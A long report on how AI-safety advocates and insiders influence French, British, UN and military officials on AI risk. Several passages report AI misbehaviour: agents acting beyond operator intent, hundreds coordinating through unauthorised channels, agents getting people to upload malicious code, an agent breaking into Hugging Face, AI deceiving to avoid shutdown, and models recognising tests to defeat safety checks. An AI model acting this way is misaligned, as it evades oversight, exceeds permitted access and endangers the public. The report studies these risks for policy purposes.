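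Some fellows had joined a cause before they applied. The opportunities board on effective altruism's main website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks" and recommends it for building "career capital", the skills and connections that help someone gain influence later. Readers who find the fellowship there were probably already interested in the movement, and Horizon then gives them a way into government. They were recruited earlier, perhaps in a university group, when they were students with no public duties to compromise.

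Others come through university careers offices such as those at Binghamton and Rutgers, and may know effective altruism only from the news. Whether Horizon is mainly a public service programme or mainly an effective altruist one would depend largely on the balance between these groups. Horizon could measure that balance by asking successful applicants how they heard of it and whether they had attended the movement's events, and it could publish the totals without names.

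The test of what someone would lose by cutting ties has different results during and after a placement. During the placement, a fellow who broke with Horizon would lose the salary and probably the post. After moving to a government payroll, the same person could cut contact with Horizon and lose very little. Fellows who arrived as committed effective altruists might still lose friends by leaving the movement, but Horizon did not create that dependence and cannot end it.

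## Advising ministers' offices and civil servants in Europe

A fellow works inside the office that needs the expertise, while the staff of CeSIA in Paris try to become just as useful to ministers' offices from an outside organisation. Segerie, who runs CeSIA, says about 70 per cent of their work is private memos and letters, each to a single policymaker. Little of this work becomes public, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from him. He moved to it from technical research and at first found it "alien and slightly distasteful".

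### Three ways to approach an official

When Segerie began meeting officials, he delivered prepared talking points regardless of what they were working on. He calls this the "bazooka". It is tempting for anyone who expects only one meeting and thinks a catastrophe may be a few years away. In a parliament it does limited damage, because an advocate who annoys one member can approach hundreds of others. But only three or four people in a government may matter for AI policy, and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can end the advocate's access to the whole government.

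Segerie now recommends that outsiders start as a "useful assistant", helping an official with whatever they have to deal with this month, even if it has nothing to do with catastrophe. They might write a short note on a question that puzzles the official, or introduce them to someone they ought to know. The notes often reassure officials politically. For example, Segerie points out that another official document already uses a certain phrase, so the official can safely repeat it. He also tells political advisers that supporting "red lines", meaning limits that nobody may cross in building or using AI, carries little risk, citing a CeSIA poll in which French people favoured them by nine to one.

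Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question that does concern severe risks. By then the outsider has become a "trusted advisor" and can speak frankly to someone inclined to listen. Segerie recounts in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that after Anthropic announced Mythos, people in ministers' offices asked him whether it was just hype. He told them that Anthropic was good at marketing and that the raw capabilities were somewhat inflated, but that the trend was real. Anthropic could not credibly have given that answer itself. Segerie admits that CeSIA made mistakes and moved too slowly to take full advantage of the opportunity.

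Patience is an awkward strategy for advisers who think time is short, because they could spend a year writing helpful notes for an official who changes posts before asking the important question. Segerie accepts that advisers must eventually explain the danger or risk becoming sycophants, but he does not say when they should do so.

### Two questions for AI companies

Segerie's most concrete example comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Its reporting framework is a list of questions about how companies manage the risks of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the framework and publishes the answers of companies that choose to take part. CeSIA helped to work on the questions and, by Segerie's account, successfully pushed for some on how companies protect whistleblowers and on the thresholds at which a model's severe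 risks would become unreasonable unless the company reduced them.

A company that answers such a question has to describe a policy, admit that it has none, or give an evasive answer that journalists and regulators can read. If it names a threshold, outsiders can later ask whether a new model has crossed it. Employees are likely to know first, so asking about whistleblowers makes the question about thresholds more useful. However, nobody can fine a company for a vague answer, and it can ignore the questions entirely.

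At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading AI companies had already promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and CeSIA's question closely follows the wording of that promise. This illustrates Segerie's method well, since officials could accept the question without going beyond what companies had agreed to. It also makes his claim harder to assess, because anyone else working on the questionnaire could have borrowed the same wording.

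Segerie says the changes are publicly checkable, or soon will be. Comparing the old and new questionnaires would show that someone added the questions, but only dated drafts or emails could show that it was CeSIA. If he is right, CeSIA secured a small official change. That would not mean any company had become safer, though the published answers may eventually give some evidence of that.

### What a serving official can use

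One official has advised ministers, and occasionally a head of government, for ten years. The official receives proposals from lobbyists, bureaucrats, analysts and citizens, and has no time to do original research on any of them. He or she therefore wants a few recommendations to paste into a brief, each with a cost and a deadline. They should fit policies the government has already published, and it helps if the largest and most sensitive interest groups have signed them, because that lowers the minister's political risk.

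In the official's view, organisations linked to effective altruism often fail this test because their advice is too vague to become a decision under a particular law or budget. An organisation with a more usable text will get its proposal into the brief instead. The official would also be embarrassed to show a minister a paper from a group with a name like the Existential Risk Observatory.

Segerie would agree with much of this, but the official dislikes exploratory meetings and wants visitors to bring a concrete request, whereas a useful assistant comes to listen. The official also warns outsiders never to tell politicians what is in their political interest, because politicians consider themselves the experts on that. CeSIA comes close to doing so when it presents its poll, but this may be acceptable because it shows the poll to political advisers, whose job includes such questions.

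They may also disagree about how much to ask for. Segerie thinks outside campaigners neglect "cheap asks", meaning politically easy ones such as compulsory incident reporting, while they hold out for a moratorium. A rule on incident reporting could still keep a department busy for a year. Another official regularly hears from campaigners who want something costing a few thousand pounds, but rarely has time to design any policy that costs less than £10 million. A very modest request may fail because no official finds it worth the effort.

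### A few advisers or a whole parliament

People regularly ask Segerie whether CeSIA should brief French legislators as ControlAI has briefed British ones. He leans towards no. The main law on AI in France is the European Union's AI Act, so the European Parliament has already done much of what a national parliament might do. The French president's office decides what an international summit will be about. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what France's AI safety institute works on, France's agenda when it chairs the G7, and whether France supports changes to the AI Act.

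Segerie finds it easier to talk to the two or three people who matter than to persuade a parliament. If he had three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to legislators, who can ask questions in committee and give a minister political cover.

Segerie argues that the same is true internationally, because there is no world parliament, and the G7 and the OECD work through ministers, diplomats and officials. Enforcing the AI Act depends on the EU's AI Office and on whether a commissioner is willing to fine an American company during a geopolitical crisis. The act does not cover military AI or, in his reading, models that a company uses only internally, so he expects governments to deal with those by executive decision.

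In Britain, the prime minister normally comes from the House of Commons and needs its support to stay in office. Backbenchers can therefore put pressure on the government, and some of those briefed will become ministers. A French prime minister, by contrast, is often not a member of parliament.

This contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since the French National Assembly brought down Michel Barnier's government in December 2024 and François Bayrou's in September 2025. But both votes were about the budget, so Segerie may still be right that deputies have little say on AI.

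Relying on a few advisers is risky because they leave. Segerie calls this one of the strongest objections to his approach, and expects most of an outsider's access to disappear on election day. France is due to elect a new president in 2027. Parliamentary work is slower, but an organisation that has briefed 200 legislators will still know many of them after an election. CeSIA could partly protect itself by also briefing career civil servants and by getting its advice into documents that the next adviser inherits. For example, a question in an OECD questionnaire stays there until someone removes it.

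### Competing with industry for officials' time

Safety advocates are a small minority of the people who meet officials about AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023 (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups, and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten. Industry had a somewhat smaller share of meetings with Members of the European Parliament, at 185 of 277.

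These figures stop in the autumn and do not show what anyone discussed. Many civil society groups in Brussels work on discrimination, surveillance and other rights issues, so there may have been almost no meetings about loss of control. The imbalance has persisted in other fields. In 2025, business groups accounted for 84 per cent of the meetings held by 13 commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026).

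Companies can also give officials useful help, on a scale that CeSIA cannot match. During the final negotiations on the AI Act, Meta sent governments a 134-page document with the same kind of four-column layout as the one the negotiators were using. Three columns gave the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the member states. The fourth, where negotiators would have written the draft agreement, contained Meta's proposed wording for dozens of articles and its reasons.

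A small non-profit might be able to give an official ready-to-paste text for one clause, but not for a whole law. Segerie guesses that about five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about AI risk. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that Brussels has 890 full-time technology lobbyists.

The companies got much of what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* recounts that in December 2023, negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. But the French government also wanted lighter rules, because it hoped the French start-up Mistral AI would become a European rival to OpenAI. It might have fought for them even if Google had never met a commissioner. Counting meetings therefore doesn't prove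 influence, either for industry or for safety advocates.

### When advisers stop naming the danger

One of Segerie's main measures of success is how many of CeSIA's recommendations appear in official documents that will change policy. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite what they already find acceptable. On this view, a high count may mean that governments have influenced CeSIA more than the reverse. Segerie takes the objection seriously, and it applies well to the question about thresholds. He could answer it better by recording beforehand which recommendations officials had already rejected or never considered, and counting only those.

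This dispute stems from a technical disagreement about whether adding small safety measures makes anyone safer. Insiders tend to think of safety measures as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together let little through. Suppose that a company's own tests, an outside audit and a whistleblower channel would each miss one dangerous model in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss only one dangerous model in 125 (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). However, a model that can recognise a test and plan around it may defeat the company's tests and the outside audit in the same way. If all three measures always fail together, the second and third add nothing, and one dangerous model in five still gets through.

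Segerie thinks rules and institutions are more independent of each other than technical safeguards are, because an audit, a threshold and a liability law fail for different reasons. If outsiders are right that a very capable system would get past all of these measures, officials could adopt everything CeSIA recommends and still be almost as exposed to loss of control as before.

Under Segerie's essay on insider work, a commenter who works closely with the French AI policy community warned that nobody reviews a bad private memo, whereas a bad public paper draws criticism. The commenter argued that if only a few officials matter, one poor adviser can spoil the relationship for every other group, and those groups may never learn why. The commenter also doubted that CeSIA had caused the outcomes it partly credited to itself. Segerie then added a note that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority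 of the decisions he had listed as examples of insider work.

The commenter also feared that people who want to remain trusted will avoid unwelcome subjects. Segerie has seen this happen. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he writes that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely to him about extinction are vague about it in public. He now considers it a mistake that CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more like an established institution.

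His best example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI. The text refers repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but names none, not even cyberattacks. Its drafters hoped it would gain them access to policymakers, and feared that senior officials would stop reading if it named a danger they did not believe in. Segerie hesitated for two weeks and asked the others to name the risks. CeSIA eventually declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named them.

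He calls the others thoughtful people making a defensible bet. The bet makes sense if the organisations get a meeting and explain their concerns there. It makes less sense if they all put off explaining until the next meeting, because officials will then have many letters about unacceptable risks and no idea what the organisations fear. The drafters may have been too cautious, as British staffers were about the word "extinction". Both submissions went to the same consultation, so someone could at least check which one officials followed up.

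### A warning from inside the British government

In Britain, some of the people who explain these dangers to ministers are government employees. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak created the AI Security Institute in 2023, and it has outlasted both him and his successor. It works with the national security agencies and publishes research, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Unlike CeSIA, it does not have to earn its access by doing favours. By 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was repeating such concerns, and wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

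On 7 September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the summer's incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported AI agents doing things their operators did not intend. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels they were not meant to have. Some agents had tried to get people to act for them, for instance by uploading malicious code to the internet.

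Narayan stressed that all of this had happened during testing or development, and that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented it. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biological threats and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider whether cyber security codes and guidance should deal better with autonomous AI. A UK parliamentary committee had asked in a published letter whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Narayan proposed no new legal duties for those companies.

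Less than three months later, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) was dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. They told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to extracts quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*, they also said that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun.

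Some of the directors' evidence came from AI companies. OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development. The directors also wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

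In September Narayan had mentioned that capabilities might outrun control, but surrounded the warning with reassurance. The directors made it their main point. They also show that insiders can keep naming the danger, although "potentially significant consequences for harm" understates what many of their colleagues in the field fear. As officials they had a duty to give unwelcome advice, and they did not have to worry that the prime minister would replace them with a more agreeable non-profit.

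### What Burnham announced

On the afternoon of 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wanted countries to agree on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
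- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety there. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

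Creating the committee is an official act that changes how ministers take decisions and gives AI a regular place in the prime minister's diary, but the guardrails are still proposals. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but did not oblige them to accept it. ControlAI wanted much more, including licences for developers, a regulator with legal powers, and a ban on dangerous capabilities such as autonomous self-improvement.

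The United States would also have to agree to a compact, and its president dismisses such fears. Segerie had warned in July that if Washington refused to cooperate through 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy would have to wait. Burnham has far more influence than CeSIA, but he also depends on American cooperation.

### Who or what persuaded him

Burnham's staff credit conversations he had with the institute and the heads of AI companies over the preceding days. The institute's role is the easiest to believe, because Burnham's central warning matched the directors', he had their letter published, and he gave the institute work in both the compact and the testing of models. The letter came too late to be the original cause, since governments do not normally design a cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign between Sunday and Monday. It probably put on record what the directors had already told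 him in person.

The institute had been studying loss of control for years, under ministers who talked about it far more than they acted on it. By the autumn of 2026, there was new evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, much of it from the AI companies. In September, the companies' chiefs had also called for slower development and urgent legislation in the United States (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). This made it easier for Burnham to demand outside checks without seeming hostile to the industry. He did not speak to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind until 28 November, so those calls more likely confirmed his plans than inspired them.

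A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions may help explain why the prime minister himself took up the subject in late November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the attack happened the week before he spoke, and Burnham thought its speed and nature showed that the attackers had used AI. The summer's incidents do not explain his involvement, since they had already produced a response in September, mostly money and security advice.

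The attack explains some of what he announced, such as a review of every department's cyber defences and a planned amendment to the cyber security bill. But on the available facts it was a case of misuse, and a government worried only about hackers would have had no reason to warn the world about AI building itself. The meeting with the Liaison Committee may also have mattered, because prime ministers know the dates of these sessions in advance and like to have something to announce.

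The parliamentary campaign has a weaker claim. Burnham decided to use the G20 presidency, as MPs and peers had asked in their September letter, but he did not back the superintelligence bill, which they had also requested. Any prime minister about to chair the G20 might have thought of using it, and others besides ControlAI's supporters were asking for a deal. After Anthropic researchers' warnings in September, the former cabinet minister Darren Jones wrote to Burnham in favour of a treaty on superintelligence that would not ban innovation, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This was closer to what Burnham eventually proposed. The campaign may have helped mainly by showing him that politicians of several parties would not laugh at him.

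Most likely, the institute's staff gave Burnham the argument, the companies supplied new evidence for it, and the cyberattack made it urgent. If so, Britain is the best example so far of insiders changing a government's priorities, but they had a public budget and direct access to companies' models, which CeSIA lacks. Some of the institute's staff had also come through programmes such as ML4Good, so recruiting people before they entered government may have helped make the advice possible.

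The government's files could settle part of the question. The institute deserves more of the credit if officials had proposed the cabinet committee before the attack, and the campaign also deserves more if the first draft mentions the September letter. British governments usually release such papers after about 20 years, but the Liaison Committee could find out sooner by asking Burnham who first suggested the cabinet committee to him, and when.

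## Engaging diplomats and officials at the United Nations

Nobody at the United Nations has the kind of power that lets a British prime minister create a cabinet committee on AI simply by deciding to. The UN's 193 member states act through their permanent missions in New York and usually also in Geneva, which are in effect embassies to the UN. The diplomats there speak for their governments, and on an important text the foreign ministry at home tells them what to support, what to oppose and which words to insist on.

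Suppose a diplomat leaves a briefing convinced that people could lose control of AI, and wants to add a sentence about it to a UN General Assembly resolution. She first has to write to her capital, where the official who reads her message did not attend the briefing and may need to consult the ministries for technology, trade and defence. If they agree, she takes the sentence to the group of countries hers negotiates with, and then to everyone else. Any delegation that dislikes it can usually get it softened, because diplomats prefer to adopt texts without a vote. Even if the sentence survives, the resolution will not bind any company or government.

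A diplomat has more freedom if her government has no position on AI. A small country's foreign ministry may employ nobody who follows AI, so its UN mission may end up drafting its own instructions. A briefing could quickly change such a country's position, but the country probably has no large AI companies to regulate.

### The Dialogue and the panel

The main UN forum on the subject is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established it by resolution 79/325, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

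The Assembly asked the Dialogue to facilitate discussion for up to two days a year, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Despite its size, the Dialogue does not negotiate anything, and its first session ended with a summary written by the two chairs. It will meet in New York in May 2027 and so far has no mandate to meet after that.

A scientific panel of 40 experts from all regions informs these meetings. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI's dangers is clear, it may be too late to act. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry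 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. Delegations received a warning much like the one advocates give, but had to look elsewhere for policies to propose.

The UN's staff, the secretariat, organise meetings and draft reports but cannot adopt them. The secretary-general, António Guterres, can draw attention to a subject. According to IISD, which reports on UN meetings, he told the Dialogue that the priorities should be safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so advocates who have persuaded his advisers will have to start again with his successor's advisers.

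### Courses for missions

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, specialises in working with UN diplomats and officials. It began in 2021 to help the UN reduce global catastrophic risks, and narrowed its work to AI in 2023. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva, courses in New York in English and French, live demonstrations of AI, and workshops for diplomats negotiating the design of the panel and the Dialogue. The institute also privately advises individual officials. It tells diplomats about loss of control and also about AI's possible benefits for development and the climate, which suits governments that mainly want to know what AI can do for them.

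In February 2024 it worked with Costa Rica's mission and UNITAR, the UN's training institute, to teach a course for missions in New York. Over 60 people from dozens of countries attended. The course included an introduction to the technology, a session on risks and opportunities, an exercise in imagining the future, and sessions on how the world might govern AI. A researcher from Google DeepMind was one of the guests. The organisers timed the course for the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states promised to create the panel and the Dialogue, so the diplomats could use what they learned right away.

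UNITAR (2024) reports who came and what the sessions covered, but not whether anyone understood AI better afterwards or negotiated differently. One participant, Maritza Chan, the Costa Rican ambassador who helped open the course, became unusually influential when she and Spain's ambassador later led the negotiations on the panel and the Dialogue. Diplomats who lead negotiations write the successive drafts, and during 2025 the Simon Institute was sending in recommendations on how to design both bodies. Chan was evidently interested in AI before the course, since her mission helped to host it, but the institute had a working relationship with someone who could put a good suggestion straight into the text. Comparing each of its dated recommendations with the next draft would show which suggestions appeared in the recommendations first.

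The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also in Geneva, does similar work on military AI, with studies and briefings for delegates to arms talks. Diplomats can also learn about AI without hearing about catastrophe. UNITAR advertises a two-hour session for Geneva missions and UN staff on AI and diplomatic decision-making, titled *Free Face to face Briefing on Decision Intelligence*. If a mission has one person covering all technology questions, that person may attend only one such event.

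Very few organisations concerned with extreme risks try to reach the UN. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie counts fewer than five core AI safety organisations that spend any time on it, leaving aside the Dialogue itself. Senior people have told him that an institution was "already covered" when one person had given one talk there in 2023. To his knowledge, CeSIA was the first group to present on loss of control at three major international institutions, which he does not name publicly. By contrast, the UN climate convention admits 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, though he acknowledges that the comparison is loose because these include industry groups.

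### AI Safety Connect and the red lines campaign

AI Safety Connect holds events twice a year, at the international AI summits and during the General Assembly. For September 2025 it planned to bring together about 100 senior people from UN agencies, governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, according to its announcement in Electronics Media. Bengio gave a keynote speech, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke at its session at the Delhi summit the following February. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises that session.

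A side event lets officials hear scientists they would not otherwise meet and see which other governments are interested, but it has no standing in any negotiation. An organiser can judge from the number and seniority of guests whether the invitations worked. Attendance is the bottom step on the ladder of outcomes. Well under 100 officials attended the New York event, because the guests also included company staff and academics.

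The September event also introduced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie initiated and Ressa announced at the General Assembly. Its signatories, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

The phrase "red lines" has spread. Guterres used it at the Dialogue, and more than 200 of the 1,534 written submissions called for red lines. Segerie describes these calls as spontaneous, but his campaign had been public for months by then, and organisations that had signed it would naturally repeat the phrase. Others may have taken it from ordinary diplomacy, where it is common. Two governments can also want red lines while one is thinking of child abuse images and the other of AI that copies itself. The campaign may have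 contributed to this vagueness. Segerie now thinks it was a mistake to remove a detailed explanation of the risks from the campaign's FAQ.

Bengio and Ressa both supported the Call, but as chairs of the scientific panel they declined to recommend anything. The British Civil Service Code would require similar restraint of them, so a campaign cannot expect much direct help from supporters who take up impartial posts.

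### Searching 1,534 submissions

Governments, companies, universities and civil society sent the written submissions during six months of consultation before the Dialogue. CeSIA collected them and searched for particular terms. A reader who posts as cloud then used the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every submission for discussion of loss of control or similar dangers. In response, Segerie had another model review the 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had labelled as being about AI pursuing its own goals.

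| What the search looked for | How | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Exact text | 518 | 34% |
| Biorisk | Exact text | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | Exact text | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | Exact text | 15 | 1% |
| "takeover" | Exact text | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Concern about loss of control in any words | AI model reads all 1,534 | 108 | 7% |
| Extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | AI model reads 64 | about 9 | 0.6% |

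Searching for exact terms misses statements that describe a danger in other words. The African Union wrote that AI could itself "be the 'bad actor'" and use deception to avoid being shut down, which clearly describes loss of control without the word "takeover". South Korea's AI Safety Institute warned that regulation might come too late once AI passes a certain level of capability. A search for "superintelligence" also misses "superintelligent" and the abbreviation ASI, and English terms miss the same idea in French or Spanish.

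The comparison with "cyber" is also unfair because the term appears within "cybersecurity", "cyberbullying" and the names of government agencies, so many of the 518 submissions may mention the subject only in passing. "Takeover" is a term used among people who already worry about AI. Seven per cent is therefore a much better estimate of how many submissions raise loss of control, though it depends on a model's judgement of what counts. Segerie added the correction to his essay and kept his narrower claim that under one per cent raise existential risk explicitly, which can also be right. He further suggests that the low figure results from self-censorship, but this is harder to support from the submissions alone, because someone who fears losing control of a power grid may not expect extinction.

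These figures are also weak evidence of diplomats' views, since most submissions did not come from governments. More usefully, Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with acquiring the skills, data and computing power to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The themes CADE picks out from the chairs' summary are similar to the governments' priorities. The gap between rich and poor countries is prominent among them, and loss of control is absent.

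Segerie recommends writing to consultations because so few people raise extreme risks there. A submission takes little effort, and one on loss of control will stand out. However, if many groups follow his advice before May 2027, the next count of such submissions will rise even if no official has changed their mind. It would be better to count speeches by national delegations, since their governments have usually approved what they say.

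### Who talks about AGI, and who listens

After attending the Delhi summit in February 2026, Dean Ball offered an explanation for officials' lack of interest in human-level AI. According to Segerie, Ball found that people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite and slightly discrediting because they see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea.

At the India AI Impact Summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI could arrive within five, while the Indian government put up posters saying that AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE" (TIME). The American delegation rejected global governance of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. An official from a poorer country could easily conclude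 that talk of superintelligence was part of a sales pitch, or an excuse for keeping the best technology in American hands.

Segerie replies that if officials distrust the messenger, the field needs advocates who are independent of American companies. One such advocate is Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank. He spoke in Delhi about both AGI and superintelligence, and told an Indian news agency that India had a "crucial role" in bringing countries together (Asianet Newsable (2026)). The UN panel may be even better placed, because it sells no products and its members come from every region.

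But Ball is an American who had worked in the Trump White House, and by Segerie's own account he changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand. Nationality was evidently not decisive there. Officials may also have a good reason to care more about access than about control. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. For a government with almost no computing power, the most likely way for AI to go badly is that others get rich from it first.

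China and the United States both offer help with that. In June 2026, 34 countries joined an American statement on AI and growth, and a month later 29 signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. An independent advocate can remove the suspicion that loss of control is an American invention, but has no computing power to offer. The African Union's submission suggests that officials can hold both concerns, so advocates don't need to ask them to choose.

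### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, far longer than they have discussed superintelligence. Campaigners formed an international coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, in 2013. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) reports that by late 2016 the treaty's members had held three informal meetings of experts, and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed a letter warning of an arms race. The members then set up a formal group of government experts.

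The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2021 the convention's main conference failed to agree on steps towards new law. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, published a campaign statement blaming a minority of states, including the United States and Russia. In 2023 the parties told the expert group to keep working for ten days a year until 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations meeting transcript (2026).

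Over those years, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supplied delegates with legal arguments, and campaigners gave them the phrase "meaningful human control", which many governments took up in their own statements. The ICRC wrote to states again before the November 2026 conference, in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. In a briefing on that autumn's meetings, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments to call for negotiations at the General Assembly in October and, in November, to support a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The ministers' adviser who wanted text to paste into a brief could have used the briefing almost unchanged.

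By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). By the time of the conference, around 100 states wanted binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats argued over a handful of words on the last night, finishing after four in the morning on 21 November (*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, The News International, 2026). The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much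 worse", and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Diplomats are very slow" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement.

The decision is an official act, but it only obliges governments to keep talking. The delegates had been hearing the case for 13 years from scientists, lawyers, the Red Cross and the pope, which suggests that officials can fail to act even when the problem has been explained to them. The governments that blocked binding rules did so because they make such weapons or want to, and another briefing for their diplomats in Geneva would not have changed that.

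Superintelligence may differ from autonomous weapons because a country that loses control of its own AI would be among the victims, whereas an army that owns an autonomous weapon expects to gain from it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to accept limits. If so, the people to convince are in Washington and Beijing, and briefing the missions of the other 191 member states would help mainly by giving the United States and China partners to negotiate with.

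Campaigners can also leave a forum where one country can block any agreement. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that campaigners against landmines did so after a single failed conference in 1996, and campaigners against cluster munitions after one failure in 2006. Each group soon had a treaty, negotiated among willing governments, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A landmine ban still protects people in the countries that sign it, but a superintelligence ban without the United States and China would make its signatories no safer from a system built elsewhere. Such a ban would leave out about nine-tenths of the computing power that the UN panel counted.

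## Engaging military officers and defence officials

The US and Chinese governments will each ask their armed forces what they would lose under any limit on superintelligence before accepting it. Officers are harder for outsiders to reach than most other officials are, and an officer who comes to share an outsider's fears can seldom act on them alone.

### What a worried colonel can do

A member of parliament worried by a briefing on AI can ask a question in parliament the next day, but a colonel has to take the concern to a general, who may already have orders to bring the system into service. Lushenko (2026) observes in *AI, trust, and the war room* that senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI once politicians and top commanders want it. They do have some freedom over how to develop it, train people on it and use it. A sensible request to an officer therefore concerns how the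 system is tested or used, not whether the country should have it.

Secrecy makes it even harder to give useful advice. CeSIA's method in Paris is to help officials with their current work, but an officer working on a classified system cannot describe the problem to a visitor without clearance. If the visitor's advice leads to a stricter test, the public may never hear about it.

Officers also owe their government political neutrality. Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, cites political scientist Samuel Huntington's account of a bargain in which politicians let officers run military operations and officers stay out of politics. A serving officer who signed ControlAI's statement would strain that bargain, which is separate from the impartiality rules that cover other federal employees. Retired officers can sign, which makes them valuable to advocates.

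Officers already care about control because they are accountable for what their weapons do. They don't need to believe in superintelligence to worry about a system that does something nobody ordered. Lushenko defines trust in a machine as a decision to use it in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected, and notes that the Pentagon uses a similar definition.

### Loss of control in military terms

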